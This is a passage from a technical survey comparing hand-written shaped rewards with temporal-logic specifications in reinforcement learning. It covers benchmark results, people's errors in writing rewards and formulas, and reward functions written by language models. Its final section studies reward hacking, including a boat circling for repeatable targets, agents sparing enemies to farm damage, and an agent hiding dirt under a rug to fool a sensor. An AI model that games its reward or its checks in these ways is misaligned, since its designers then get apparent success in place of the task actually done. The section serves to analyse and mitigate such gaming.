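Acrobot, in which the agent must swing a two-part pendulum up to a target height, accounts for most of the gap between the two monitors. Without it, the quantitative monitor's lead shrinks from 12 points to under 5. The two monitors also used different specifications on Acrobot. The true-or-false version gave reaching the height a weight of 10, while the quantitative version gave it 50 and added a clause that rewarded upward speed. Some of the jump from 5 to 95 per cent may come from that added clause, which is hand-designed shaping.

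In most of the grid worlds, both monitors used true-or-false propositions, because distances that ignored obstacles had led agents to the wrong squares. The near-ties in Cliff Walking and Island Navigation are therefore expected. In Frozen Lake, however, the scores differ by 3 points, far beyond the stated margins of 0.1, even though both monitors had the same formulas and propositions. Something other than reward density can evidently change these scores by a few points, so the small differences elsewhere in the table deserve little weight.

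Some manual rewards had the advantage of using information that the agent could not observe, which the specifications did not use. The quantitative monitor had a different advantage, because the score often measured the same quantities that it rewarded. In Mountain Car, the score was the monitor's own measure of closeness to the goal. In Cart Pole, it was the average of the monitor's two propositions, closeness to a target position and balance, but the manual reward still did better.

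Adalat and Belardinelli also recorded how many episodes passed before the reward levelled off, which is a poor measure of learning speed by itself. In Island Navigation, where the agent must reach a goal without stepping into water, the reward levelled off after 71 and 144 episodes for agents with the monitors and after 1,302 for agents with the manual reward, but the agents with the monitors had learned worse policies. In most of the control tasks, the reward never levelled off under most of the methods.

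### Ranked requirements against expert rewards

Berducci, Aguilar and colleagues (2025), in *HPRS*, compared their ranked potential with five other rewards on eight robotics tasks. One was the expert reward supplied with each environment. Two came from robustness: the TLTL reward, computed once for the whole episode, and a reward computed over a sliding window. The last two were weighted sums of the requirements, one with equal weights and one that gave more weight to safety. They trained ten agents per reward and task and ran each for 50 test episodes. This table shows the share of episodes that met both the safety and the target requirements, in per cent, leaving out the second weighted sum:

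| Task | Expert reward | HPRS | Whole-run robustness | Windowed robustness | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole with obstacle | 78 | 87 | 0 | 0 | 90 |
| Lunar lander with obstacle | 72 | 91 | 0 | 49 | 91 |
| Bipedal walker | 99 | 96 | 45 | 0 | 40 |
| Bipedal walker, rough ground | 29 | 85 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Driving a lap | 74 | 73 | 32 | 0 | 69 |
| Following a car | 97 | 99 | 12 | 0 | 73 |
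| Four-legged robot | 96 | 90 | 0 | 0 | 73 |
| Humanoid robot | 99 | 74 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

HPRS and the expert reward each did better on four tasks. HPRS has the higher average, 87 per cent against 81, but this lead comes entirely from the walker on rough ground. Without that task, the averages are 87 for HPRS and 88 for the expert reward. Berducci and colleagues limit their result to the training budget they used, so the expert reward might have caught up on rough ground with more training, though HPRS would still have learned faster there.

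The robustness rewards did far worse. On the humanoid, agents trained on whole-run robustness met the safety requirement in 99 per cent of episodes but never reached the target. This looks like the shadowing problem, in which one clause sets the score and progress on the others has no effect. The equal-weight sum matched or beat HPRS on the first two tasks but failed completely on the humanoid, which shows how unreliable fixed weights can be.

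When the score also counts comfort, such as smooth steering and an upright posture, HPRS beats the expert reward on seven of the eight tasks. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because Berducci and colleagues wrote the comfort requirements and HPRS rewards exactly those, while the people who wrote the expert rewards had not seen them. The learning curves have the same bias because they plot a score built from the same list of requirements. That score gives 1 point for safety, 0.5 for the target and up to 0.25 for comfort. The tuning favored the original rewards for one of the two learning algorithms, because the researchers chose its settings while training on those rewards.

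*HPRS* also reports an ablation, an experiment that removes one part of a method to see what it contributes. When the comfort requirements were removed, the share of time that the walker on flat ground kept its body within the comfortable angle fell from 80 to 33 per cent, and smooth control in the driving task fell from 70 to 32 per cent. Some requirements were instead met more often. The car stayed above its minimum speed 89 per cent of the time, up from 48 per cent, probably because gentle steering and high speed conflict on a tight track.

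Comfort appears only in the potential, so these changes probably occurred because the agents found a different good policy first, or because training stopped before they reached an optimum.

### An earlier win for robustness

Whole-run robustness had looked much better when its inventors, Li and colleagues, tested it. They trained a simulated three-joint arm on two tasks. In the first, the arm had 200 steps to reach a goal and stay there while avoiding two obstacles. In the second, it had 500 steps to visit three goals in a fixed order while avoiding three obstacles. They compared robustness with two rewards of their own design, one discrete and one continuous. For the first task, the discrete reward was 5 at the goal, −2 inside an obstacle and 0 elsewhere. The continuous reward was a weighted sum that decreased with distance from the correct goal and increased with distance from the obstacles.

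On the first task, the continuous reward did about as well as robustness. On the second, robustness did clearly better, and the arm learned nothing useful from the discrete reward. To make the comparison fairer to the manual rewards, Li and colleagues searched over the weights of the continuous reward and reported the best result. They also tried a version of the learning algorithm that can use rewards at every step. But each curve averages only four runs, and all of them plot robustness, which one group of agents was trained to maximise. The continuous reward also kept giving the arm credit for moving away from obstacles it had already cleared, which a more careful designer might have avoided.

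Li and colleagues' test on a physical robot doesn't have the scoring problem. A Baxter robot had about six seconds per attempt to put a slice of bread into a toaster. The policy trained on robustness succeeded in all ten trials. The policy trained on a manual reward failed because it never learned when to open the gripper. Li and colleagues tuned that reward's three weights by hand, since an exhaustive search on a real robot would have taken too long. This is an advantage of the formula, although they also had to rescale the gripper's margins by hand to make robustness work.

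The same kind of reward later scored zero on five of the eight tasks in *HPRS*. Li and colleagues' algorithm compares whole runs, which suits a reward that arrives once per episode, while the algorithms in *HPRS* learn from individual steps. The *HPRS* tasks also had up to seven requirements, so more clauses could overshadow one another. In each paper, the researchers compared their own method with versions of rival methods that they had written or adapted themselves.

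Who wrote the manual rewards may also affect the results. Manual rewards won most often in Adalat and Belardinelli's tests and matched the specification-based rewards in those of Berducci and colleagues. In these two papers, nearly all the manual rewards came from the designers of the environments. Manual rewards did worst in the tests by Li and colleagues, who wrote both kinds of reward themselves. Three papers are too few to establish a pattern, but a win for a specification-based reward is more convincing when somebody else wrote and tuned the manual reward.

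### One automaton, several rewards

Kwon and colleagues removed some of these differences by comparing only rewards derived from automata. They compared their method with three reward-machine methods that already used potential-based shaping: Q-learning for reward machines, counterfactual experience, and the hierarchical method with a separate policy for each transition. Another baseline gave a reward of 1 for every transition that brought the automaton closer to acceptance. They did not test a manually written reward, so the experiments cannot show whether one would have done better.

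The comparisons covered four environments: an office, a taxi that carries a passenger, a box of moving balls to touch in order, and a running robot with five markers to pass. Each environment had a predictable version, a noisy version, and an infeasible version in which the agent could not complete at least one subgoal. Each method was run ten times, and its current policy was tested at regular intervals during training.

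The adaptive rewards generally led to better policies sooner. In most of the predictable environments, the agents eventually succeeded every time. The exception was the noisy office, where Q-learning for reward machines and counterfactual experience both did better than the adaptive rewards.

The widest gap appeared in the infeasible tasks, but it is weak evidence about learning speed. Every method had a success rate of zero there, so Kwon and colleagues compared returns in a test environment that gave a reward of 1 for each completed subgoal. Their method also rewards partial progress, while adding a potential does not increase the total reward for it. The test therefore scored the agents trained with potentials on an objective that their reward did not include.

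The adaptive method also needs tuning. One setting is N, the number of episodes between updates. A larger N delayed learning in the infeasible tasks, because the agent waited longer for each correction, but helped in the feasible ones, because the agent had more time to learn before the reward changed. A designer often doesn't know in advance which kind of task the agent faces. Kwon and colleagues suggest starting with N equal to the training budget divided by the number of automaton states. They also advise keeping the penalty for each step without progress very small, around 0.001 or 0.0001, so that it doesn't outweigh the rewards for progress. The formula doesn't set these values, so the designer must still choose them, though this is easier than balancing a dozen hand-written terms.

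### As the task gets longer

None of these experiments isolates the effect of task length. Walking on rough ground is harder than walking on flat ground in many ways besides the number of decisions, and the two arm tasks differ in their obstacles as well as their goals. Jothimurugan and colleagues came closer by extending one navigation task from one leg to four. On each leg, the robot had to visit one of two corners and then reach the next region, avoiding obstacles throughout. The four-leg task therefore has eight subgoals in sequence.

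The experiments compared DiRL, which plans over separately trained subtasks, with seven other methods. Four of these used reward machines, and the other three were SPECTRL's compiled reward, TLTL robustness and R-AVI. The four-leg comparison leaves out TLTL. The plots show the probability of satisfying the specification against the number of samples, up to about 4 million samples for one leg and 17.5 million for four. The sample budget thus grew roughly in proportion to the length of the task. A budget that grew this way would soon be too small if every leg had to succeed by luck in the same episode.

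According to the tutorial, DiRL scales well to complex specifications and beat earlier methods on a robotic pick-and-place task with fewer than 400,000 samples. In the original paper, Jothimurugan and colleagues report that turning the whole specification into one reward scales poorly when a task requires high-level planning.

The navigation task suits DiRL well because the easier corner to reach may be a bad place to continue from. DiRL also starts training episodes from the middle of the task, while an agent trained on one reward for the whole task must get through the early legs each time to practise the later ones. Salimans and Chen gained a great deal from restarts in Montezuma's Revenge without changing the reward, so some of DiRL's advantage may come from where its episodes begin. Its results are good evidence for dividing up a long task, but weaker evidence about which reward to use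 within each part.

### Planning with a learned model

Hau and Abate (2026), in *Efficient Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Temporal Logic Specifications*, argue that agents that learn only from rewards struggle with temporal logic because they get a positive reward only when the whole formula is satisfied. Their agent keeps a probability distribution over possible models of the environment and updates it after every step. Before acting, it samples models from this distribution and searches ahead in them, tracking the formula's automaton. When a simulated run reaches a part of the automaton from which the formula can no longer be satisfied, the search gives that run a value of 0 and stops.

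Hau and Abate found that their model-based agent satisfied formulas more often, and with fewer samples, than agents without a model. That comparison changes both the learning algorithm and the reward, so it does not separate their effects. In an ablation, their planning algorithm was clearly better at satisfying the tasks than the standard one it builds on. The agent's performance therefore depended on how it planned with its model, not just on having one.

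Adalat and Belardinelli argue that, for agents without a model of the environment, automatic shaping helps a reward machine only when the machine is simple, because the potential does not depend on the environment's states and actions. Kwon and colleagues gave a potential to all three of their reward-machine baselines, so their main comparison does not test this claim.

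## Errors made in writing rewards and specifications

The case for formulas rests partly on the assumption that people make fewer mistakes in logic than in choosing numbers. Researchers have measured both kinds of mistakes, but in separate studies with different tasks, so comparing the error rates directly would mean little. Both kinds are common, even among experts working on small problems.

### Rewards written by experts

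Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, reviewed the reward functions in 19 publications on self-driving cars. They judged that 13, and possibly 15, contained reward shaping. Some designers rewarded the car for staying near the centre of its lane or for passing other vehicles, and one penalised it for changing lanes. A car that rarely changes lanes is usually driving well, but the penalty also discourages it from moving away from a pedestrian who is behaving unpredictably.

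Knox and colleagues proposed eight checks for reward functions. The first is for shaping that lacks a safety guarantee, and the second is for pairs of drives whose ranking under the reward differs from most people's. The third is for how much risk is worth taking under the reward. If completing a trip gives 10, a crash gives −100 and staying parked gives 0, then driving with crash probability p has an expected reward of 10(1 − p) − 100p. This is positive whenever p is below 1/11, so the best policy is to drive even with a 1 in 12 chance of crashing. Most of the published reward functions failed each of these three checks.

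Booth and colleagues watched thirty experts design rewards for a simple task. An agent in a 4-by-4 grid finds food in one corner and water in another. It can eat only when it isn't thirsty, and at each step it becomes thirsty with probability 0.1. Its score is the number of steps, out of 200, on which it is not hungry. Each expert chose a learning algorithm, its settings and a reward function to train the best agent they could. In 53 per cent of cases, the best policy under the expert's reward was not the best policy for the task.

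Booth and colleagues traced many of these errors to experts scoring how good each situation was compared with the others, when the agent maximises the sum of rewards over time. For example, a designer might give 1 when the agent has just eaten, 0.5 when it is hungry but not thirsty, and −1 when it is both. This ranking is sensible, but if the food is six steps from the water, an agent that walks back and forth to eat averages only about 0.2 per step, because it spends so long walking back thirsty. It earns more, at least 0.35 per step on average, if it stands at the water and keeps drinking without ever eating.

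Booth and colleagues report that 68 per cent of the experts also overfit the reward to their own set-up, meaning that another reward would have done better across a wider range of algorithms and settings. In a separate experiment, they trained agents on more than 5,000 reward functions for this task, varying the discount factor, the learning rate and the algorithm. The reward functions' ranking under one set-up was largely uncorrelated with their ranking under another. This is another reason to be cautious about comparisons of learning speed, since a hand-written reward may do worse only because its designer tuned it for a different algorithm.

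### How people misread formulas

Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022), in *Little Tricky Logic*, began their study after two of them attended a talk on robot planning. The speaker's short introduction to LTL contained a mistake, which neither the speaker nor an audience with some knowledge of LTL noticed. They first used the answers of 90 students to find revealing questions, and then tested three more groups on translating between English and LTL. The table shows the share of wrong answers, in per cent:

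| Group | Formula to English | English to formula |
|---|---|---|
| 57 students in a logic course | 23 | 47 |
| 29 researchers who had used LTL | 15 | 28 |
| 11 students who explained their reasoning aloud | 24 | 47 |

Writing formulas, which a designer has to do, produced about twice as many errors as reading them. Sometimes the English question was ambiguous. In the first group, 18 of the wrong formulas were correct for a reasonable reading of the question that the researchers hadn't intended.

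The most common error in writing was to leave out "always". In the grid with the key, this would give

F(key ∧ F(door ∧ F goal)) ∧ ¬lava,

which forbids lava only at the first step. After that, the agent may walk on it as often as it likes. Another common error was to assume that F refers to the first time something happens. Someone who wants the agent to pick up the key exactly once might write F(pickup ∧ X G ¬pickup), or "eventually there is a pickup, and none after it". An agent that picks the key up fifty times and then stops satisfies this formula. Many people also believed that φ U ψ can hold even if ψ never does.

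Experts can misread formulas too. Some students in the study translated a sentence about a red light as G red U ¬red. This formula holds whenever the light is off at the first step, because "until" requires nothing of its first part if the second part is already true. Greenman and colleagues mistakenly call the formula unsatisfiable, reasoning that a light that is always red can never stop being red.

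*STL: Surprisingly Tricky Logic* (Siu, Leahy and Mann, 2023) tested whether people could tell if a whole specification guarantees the intended result, which is closer to a designer's final check than judging one short formula at a time. In the study, 62 people, 13 of them familiar with formal methods, judged STL specifications for a grid-based game of capture the flag. The blue team had to fetch a flag and bring it home while avoiding stationary red agents. For each specification, participants said whether every plan that satisfied it would win, some such plan could lose, or no plan could satisfy it.

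They were right 45 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent for random guessing. Showing the specification in English or as a decision tree made no significant difference, so unfamiliar symbols cannot fully explain the errors. People who knew formal methods did somewhat better on average, but they were as confident in their wrong answers as in their right ones.

Participants usually judged valid specifications correctly but made the more dangerous mistake of misjudging most of those that allowed blue to lose. Siu and colleagues suggest that people may have stopped checking once they found one winning plan. A designer who does this will approve a formula that also permits failures, and an agent in training may well find them. Siu and colleagues also reviewed 25 papers from 2012 to 2022 that described temporal logic specifications as interpretable or transparent. None had tested this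 claim on people other than the authors.

*STL: Still Tricky Logic* (Hurley, Paleja and colleagues, 2024) tested a teaching method intended to improve on this. Its 55 participants judged specifications for an agent that had to reach a target within 30 steps without coming too close to its opponents. Some participants had to back up each answer by drawing runs that satisfied the specification, either three winning runs to call it valid or one losing run to call it invalid. Accuracy was 67 per cent when a program checked whether the runs satisfied the specification, 66 per cent without this feedback, and 62 per cent in a control group that drew nothing. The differences were not significant. Overall accuracy was 65 per cent, but this is not directly comparable with the earlier 45 per cent because there were only two possible answers this time, so guessing would have given 50 per cent.

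### Letting a program look for mistakes

Programs can do part of this checking. *Temporal Logic Formalisation of ISO 34502 Critical Scenarios* (2024) describes STL Debugger, a tool that generates example signals that satisfy a formula, so the user can see whether they match the intended meaning. The research team used it to refine their formulas for critical driving scenarios and found it helpful even though they had backgrounds in logic.

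Other checks test whether a formula is satisfiable, meaning that at least one run satisfies it. If ¬φ is unsatisfiable, every run satisfies φ, so φ imposes no constraint. A clause ψ adds nothing to φ if φ ∧ ¬ψ is unsatisfiable. *STLSat* (2026), which presents a satisfiability checker for STL, describes earlier work that reduced these checks and vacuity checks to satisfiability. A vacuity check tests whether a run can satisfy a clause only because the situation it covers never arises.

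A satisfiability check would not catch the missing "always" before ¬lava. The faulty formula is satisfiable and neither of its clauses is redundant, but it describes a different task from the intended one. An example run that crosses the lava would reveal the mistake immediately, if the tool happened to generate one.

Rewards are harder than formulas to check by looking at example behavior. A program can generate runs that satisfy a formula without knowing anything about the environment. For a reward, the designer can compute the best policy and look at what that policy does, but the policy depends on the environment, and finding it in a large environment takes a full training run. This difference is a better argument for formulas than the claim that people find them easy to read.

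### Correct but too coarse to learn from

A formula can also describe the task correctly and still leave the agent unable to learn it, as in the nine-room building where the easier first room was a dead end. The same can happen within a single room. For example, a robot may have to enter a middle room and then a last room, where one corner of the middle room has a pit it cannot climb out of (a trap state). Falling into the pit counts as entering the middle room, so the formula gives the agent no reason to avoid that corner.

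Ambadkar (2026), in a thesis summary also called *Specification-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, presents AutoSpec, a program that refines such specifications. Like DiRL, it treats the specification as a graph of subgoals. When an agent fails to learn, AutoSpec finds the subgoals where it fails, examines runs of the failing policy to diagnose the cause, and applies one of four procedures:

- SeqRefine tightens a subgoal's condition, for instance to the part of the room without the pit;
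- AddRefine adds a waypoint, such as a doorway on the way to the next room;
- PastRefine divides the region in which a subtask starts, so that good and bad starting points no longer count as the same;
- OrRefine looks for an alternative path through the graph.

All four procedures are sound, meaning that any run satisfying the refined formula also satisfies the original, so the probability of satisfying the refined formula is a lower bound on the probability of satisfying the original. But a refinement may exclude runs that the original allowed, so the best policy for the refined formula may not be the best for the original. Potential-based shaping gives a stronger guarantee because it preserves the optimal policy. Soundness also does not correct a formula that was wrong to begin with. If the designer left out "always" before ¬lava, AutoSpec will refine a formula that permits lava.

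### Rewards written by language models

Language models now write rewards as well, and their mistakes resemble those of human designers. Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, asked a model to read a description of a task and return a Python function that added shaping rewards. They trained agents with PPO on nine MiniGrid tasks and on four tasks in MuJoCo, a physics simulator, under five conditions:

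1. the environment's own reward, without shaping;
2. a shaping reward that Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote in one attempt;
3. a shaping reward that the same model revised up to three times after short training runs;
4. a hand-crafted shaping reward;
5. random network distillation (RND), which gives a bonus for unfamiliar states and uses no knowledge of the task.

The table shows the average percentage success rate over the last 100 training episodes, with ten training runs per condition. The last two tasks use robot arms in MuJoCo.

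| Task | No shaping | One attempt | Revised | Hand-crafted | RND |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LavaGap | 64.4 | 38.2 | 54.4 | 63.1 | 52.3 |
| DoorKey-5×5 | 99.8 | 85.3 | 99.7 | 99.9 | 13.2 |
| DoorKey-8×8 | 2.3 | 58.3 | 97.6 | 100.0 | 0.1 |
| UnlockPickup | 0.1 | 15.8 | 24.3 | 18.9 | 0.0 |
| KeyCorridor | 11.7 | 31.2 | 86.7 | 29.2 | 10.4 |
| BlockedUnlockPickup | 0.0 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.0 |
| FourRooms | 27.2 | 19.9 | 23.3 | 17.7 | 6.1 |
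| MultiRoom-N6 | 0.0 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| ObstructedMaze | 0.5 | 7.4 | 6.6 | 6.5 | 0.0 |
| Reacher | 65.0 | 77.0 | 73.7 | 75.4 | 67.5 |
| FetchReach | 6.5 | 7.5 | 12.8 | 8.0 | 6.5 |

On DoorKey-8×8, the larger version of the key-and-door task, success rose from 2.3 per cent without shaping to 97.6 per cent with the revised reward. The hand-crafted reward did slightly better. On KeyCorridor, the revised reward did far better than the hand-crafted one, but its results varied widely between runs, and a later repeat with five runs averaged only 55 per cent. No kind of shaping helped on LavaGap or FourRooms. RND did poorly on DoorKey-5×5 because of an untuned setting. A smaller bonus solved that task in every run, but none of the three settings Wang and colleagues tried solved DoorKey-8×8.

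The rewards written in one attempt were unreliable mainly because the model sometimes wrote a bad function. Wang and colleagues trained agents on DoorKey-8×8 with every combination of five reward functions and five random seeds. The choice of function accounted for an estimated 96 per cent of the variance in success, and the seed for almost none.

Two errors recurred in the reward functions the model wrote. In one, the model got the environment wrong, for example by mixing up the numbers that stand for actions. In the other, called reward flooding, small rewards at every step add up to more than the reward for the task. One function for DoorKey-8×8 gave 0.02 for every step forward, so 50 such steps gave as much as the maximum reward for reaching the goal. The agent learned to walk in circles and succeeded about 5 per cent of the time. Another function gave 0.2 for taking the key, 0.25 for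 opening the door and 0.01 per step for holding the key while the door was still shut, so waiting 25 steps with the key gave as much reward as opening the door. The model removed the waiting bonus in its first revision, and after further changes the agent succeeded 99 per cent of the time.

To catch such errors, Wang and colleagues trained an agent for 500 episodes on each new function. If the average reward was above 0.5 but the success rate was below 20 per cent, the program warned the model that the agent might be collecting reward without doing the task. If both were below 0.1, it warned that the shaping might be too weak. The model then received its old code, the results and any warnings, and wrote a new version.

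The first warning only works when a separate measure of success exists. Two MuJoCo running tasks had no such measure, so the program recorded a success rate of zero and issued the warning every time. The model responded by deleting useful parts of its reward. Replacing the warning with one based on trends in the return stopped the false warnings, but the revised rewards still didn't reliably beat the first attempts. On one of these tasks, a hopping robot, agents without shaping did much better than agents with either version of the reward when they trained for 1,600 episodes, so the reward probably wasn't what limited performance. The program also gave false warnings on grid tasks. On KeyCorridor, switching the warning off raised success from 71 to 100 per cent, though with only three runs each.

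### Feedback or a better prompt

The gain from revision is hard to interpret because the model received a list of common mistakes when it revised its reward, but not when it first wrote it. Wang and colleagues therefore removed parts of the feedback. When the model received only its code and the numerical results, success fell to 68.6 per cent on DoorKey-8×8 and 11.5 per cent on KeyCorridor. When they restored the list of common mistakes, but not the specific warnings, success recovered to 87.6 and 70.7 per cent. Much of the benefit apparently came from telling the model what to avoid, which requires no training run.

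In a stricter test, the model got the list and a complete description of the environment before its first attempt. Wang and colleagues then compared that first function with its revised version, using the same ten training seeds for both and three different models:

| Model | Task | First attempt | Revised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5 | DoorKey-8×8 | 79.2 | 94.6 |
| Haiku 4.5 | KeyCorridor | 52.1 | 46.5 |
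| Opus 5 | DoorKey-8×8 | 91.1 | 99.9 |
| Opus 5 | KeyCorridor | 84.2 | 99.9 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | DoorKey-8×8 | 99.5 | 99.6 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | KeyCorridor | 62.7 | 77.9 |

None of the six differences was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons, but the test had too little power to rule out a benefit from revision. For Opus 5 on KeyCorridor, revision helped in four runs and changed nothing in the other six. With only four differing runs, the smallest possible p-value is 2/2⁴ = 0.125, or 0.75 after correction, so even a large improvement in those runs could not have been significant. The first attempts on DoorKey-8×8 were also much better than before, which left less to correct. With the full description, no function misused the environment's interface.

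A simple search did about as well as diagnosis. Haiku wrote two functions, the program kept the better one, and Haiku revised it twice using only the numerical results. The search used the same number of model calls and training episodes as the method with warnings. It reached 98.4 per cent on DoorKey-8×8 and 61.7 per cent on KeyCorridor, compared with 94.6 and 46.5 per cent for the method with warnings, though again neither difference was significant.

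### Formulas written by a model

Researchers have also used language models to write temporal logic. Lang2LTL, a 2023 system, translates plain-language commands into LTL for robot navigation. The more recent *Video2STL*, by Atasever and colleagues, starts from a video instead. A vision-language model first lists the events in the video using a fixed vocabulary, such as "near", "grasped" and "at goal". If the vocabulary lacks something important, the model must report the gap rather than invent a term. The model then sees only this list and writes a set of STL formulas with symbols in place of distances and time limits, so it never has to choose a number.

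A program then uses 70 per cent of the successful robot runs to set the thresholds in the formulas and the remaining 30 per cent to test them. It discards any formula that more than about a tenth of the test runs violate. This catches errors before training begins, whereas Wang and colleagues had to train an agent on each reward to find its errors. However, the method requires existing successful runs of the robot.

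Atasever and colleagues compared their method with each environment's own hand-written reward and with Text2Reward, in which a language model writes reward code from a description of the task. On four manipulation tasks, agents ended 67.0 per cent of episodes in a successful state when trained with the temporal logic formulas, 59.5 per cent with the hand-written rewards and 42.3 per cent with Text2Reward. The gap between the formulas and Text2Reward cannot be credited to temporal logic alone, because the formulas also drew on a video and on thresholds fitted to successful runs, which Text2Reward did not have.

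The worst result came from a task in which a robot arm has to stand a peg upright. Agents trained with the formulas got the peg upright in 59 per cent of episodes, but it was still upright at the end in only 5 per cent. Part of the reason is that the model's formulas made the task harder by requiring the arm to let go of the peg, as in the video, while the benchmark also counts a peg that the arm is still holding. The fitted threshold for "upright" also allowed the peg to lean past the angle at which it tips over, so the agents often let go too early. The test on held-out runs could not have caught this error because it used successful runs, which can show that a formula is too strict but not that it is too loose. Runs in which the peg fell over would have been a better test.

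## How agents exploit shaped rewards and logical specifications

An agent that collects reward for a peg about to fall over has found a gap between what the formula rewards and what the designer wants. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe et al., 2022) defines such gaps exactly. The agent trains on a proxy reward, while a true reward measures what the designer wants. The proxy is hackable if switching from some policy to another raises the expected return under the proxy but lowers it under the true reward.

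In one example, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, and its owner values each room at 1. A proxy that counts only the attic is hackable, because switching from cleaning the bedroom and the kitchen to cleaning the attic raises the proxy from 0 to 1 but lowers the true reward from 2 to 1. A proxy that counts the attic and the bedroom isn't hackable if each policy is a fixed list of rooms, but it is if policies can be random. If the robot switches from cleaning only the kitchen to cleaning the attic half of the time and otherwise doing nothing, the proxy rises from 0 to 0.5 and the true reward falls from 1 to 0.5.

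Skalse and colleagues proved that almost every proxy has this problem. If policies may be random, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all policies as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards gives every policy the same return. To see why, suppose both rewards agree on the best policy A and the worst policy C, and scale them so that A earns 1 and C earns 0. Let a third policy, B, earn 0.8 under the true reward but 0.4 under the proxy. An agent that follows A with probability 0.6 and C otherwise earns 0.6 on average under both. Switching from B to this mixture raises the proxy return and lowers the true return. Such a mixture exists unless every policy has the same scaled return under both rewards. To follow the mixture, an agent must choose randomly between A and C once and remember its choice, but a longer argument covers policies that depend only on the current state.

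This definition is strict, because a single pair of policies makes a proxy hackable even if no learning algorithm would find them. Skalse and colleagues stress that a hackable reward need not lead to hacking. They cite experiments by Pan and colleagues in which training on hand-written proxies led to hacking in five of nine settings. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses a less strict definition by Laidlaw and colleagues, which covers only proxies that correlate with the true reward under some reference policy. Such a proxy is hackable if the policy that maximises it does worse than the reference policy under the true reward.

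Potential-based shaping passes even the strict test when the true reward is the task reward, because it leaves the ranking of all policies unchanged. A derived reward passes when the true reward is the satisfaction probability and the program gives the derived reward at a fixed last step. The theorem assumes rewards that depend only on the current state and action, so for a formula, it applies to product states. With discounting and no deadline, the derived reward can fail, as it did when the agent chose a fast, risky option over a slow, certain one. If a designer wants something that neither the task reward nor the formula expresses, both kinds of reward are hackable.

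### Bonuses that agents can collect again

The bicycle that circled its starting point and the agent that kept picking up a key both exploited a bonus they could earn repeatedly. Dharna and colleagues, who collected 26 accounts of surprising behaviour by AI systems, describe a similar case in the battle game StarCraft II. A separate agent controlled each unit of an army, and the designers rewarded the agents for damaging enemies' health or shields. One type of enemy can regenerate its shields, so the agents learned to spare these enemies, wait for the shields to recover, and attack again.

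A potential equal to minus the enemy's remaining health and shields would have removed the incentive, because the agents would have lost their reward whenever a shield grew back.

It isn't always obvious that a bonus is repeatable. Whidden trained an agent to play Pokémon Red and rewarded it for every screen that differed enough from all the screens it had seen before. This should have driven the agent to explore, since each new place would earn the reward only once. But the starting town had moving water, flowers and wandering characters, which kept combining into new screens, so the agent stayed there and kept collecting the reward. Whidden fixed this by raising the threshold for what counted as a new screen.

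### Rewards for not finishing

Researchers trained an agent to maximize its score in the boat-racing game CoastRunners, assuming that a high score would mean finishing the race. Instead, the agent circled in a lagoon, knocking over three targets just as they reappeared. It caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way, but on average it scored 20 per cent more than human players. The targets gave repeatable bonuses, which the agent would have given up by finishing the race.

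Reward flooding, as in the functions that language models wrote, gives an agent a reason to delay even when nothing reappears. Suppose reaching the goal gives a reward of 10 and ends the episode, each earlier step gives a reward of c, and the discount factor γ is 0.99. Waiting forever has a discounted return of c/(1 − 0.99) = 100c, so the agent prefers waiting whenever c is above 0.1, even if the goal is on the next square.

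Researchers have observed this effect most directly in imitation learning, where a program learns the reward from demonstrations. *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) reports that agents left tasks unfinished when the learned reward was always positive. An always-negative reward led agents to finish, because finishing stopped the penalties. In simple environments, they learned to complete the task even when this reward contained no information from the demonstrations.

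*DERAIL* (2020) tests whether an algorithm is biased towards ending episodes early. Its environment has three states, and the agent can either move between two of them until time runs out or enter the third and end the episode. Every step gives +1 in one version and −1 in the other. A biased algorithm does well in the negative version and badly in the positive one, so a designer who tries only the negative version could mistake the bias for learning.

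### Terms with the wrong weights

The NetHack case comes closest in the collection to a badly weighted reward, because agents could earn more by killing monsters near the surface than by going deeper.

In the three-room example, changing the value of one room can make the proxy hackable. Suppose the owner values cleaning the attic at 1, the bedroom at 1.5 and the kitchen at 2, but the proxy gives 1 for each. For a robot with a fixed list of rooms, this proxy is unhackable. If the kitchen is worth 3 instead, the proxy still gives a higher reward for cleaning the attic and bedroom than for cleaning the kitchen alone, although the owner now prefers the kitchen, 3 to 2.5. Whether equal weights are safe therefore depends on the kitchen's value, which the designer may know only roughly.

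### Dirt under a rug

A reward can also fail because of what it measures, even if the shaping is sound. *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (Osei, 2026) uses a 5-by-5 grid with four dirty squares and a bin. The agent can carry dirt to the bin, one piece at a time, or cover it with a rug. The proxy reward is the number of squares that look clean to a cheap sensor, while the true reward is the number of pieces that reach the bin. Osei also added a shaping potential based on the distance to the next piece of dirt or to the bin. Because the shaping was potential-based, the exploit of covering dirt came from the sensor.

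Osei first tried two hand-written policies on 20 random layouts. The policy that covered all the dirt averaged 24.0 on the proxy and 0 on the true reward. The policy that carried dirt to the bin averaged 23.9 on the proxy and 3.6 on the true reward. The proxy therefore gave an agent no reason to prefer the bin, and covering the dirt takes far fewer steps.

Osei then trained two neural-network agents on one fixed layout. One received only the shaped proxy. The other also received a penalty of 2 for each piece it covered, and for still carrying a piece when the episode ended. Covering a piece raises the proxy by 1, so with the penalty it costs the agent 1 overall. The final policies did as follows:

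| | Proxy only | With penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Squares that look clean | 23 | 23 |
| Pieces covered | 2 | 0 |
| Pieces delivered | 0 | 2 |

Osei proved that the penalty captures the gap between the two rewards exactly. By the end of an episode, each piece of dirt is covered, delivered, still in the agent's hands or untouched. The first three outcomes each raise the proxy by 1, and only delivery raises the true reward, so

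increase in proxy = pieces delivered + penalised events.

If a program limited penalised events to K per episode, the agent would have to deliver at least X − K pieces, where X is the increase in the proxy. Osei did not test such a limit.

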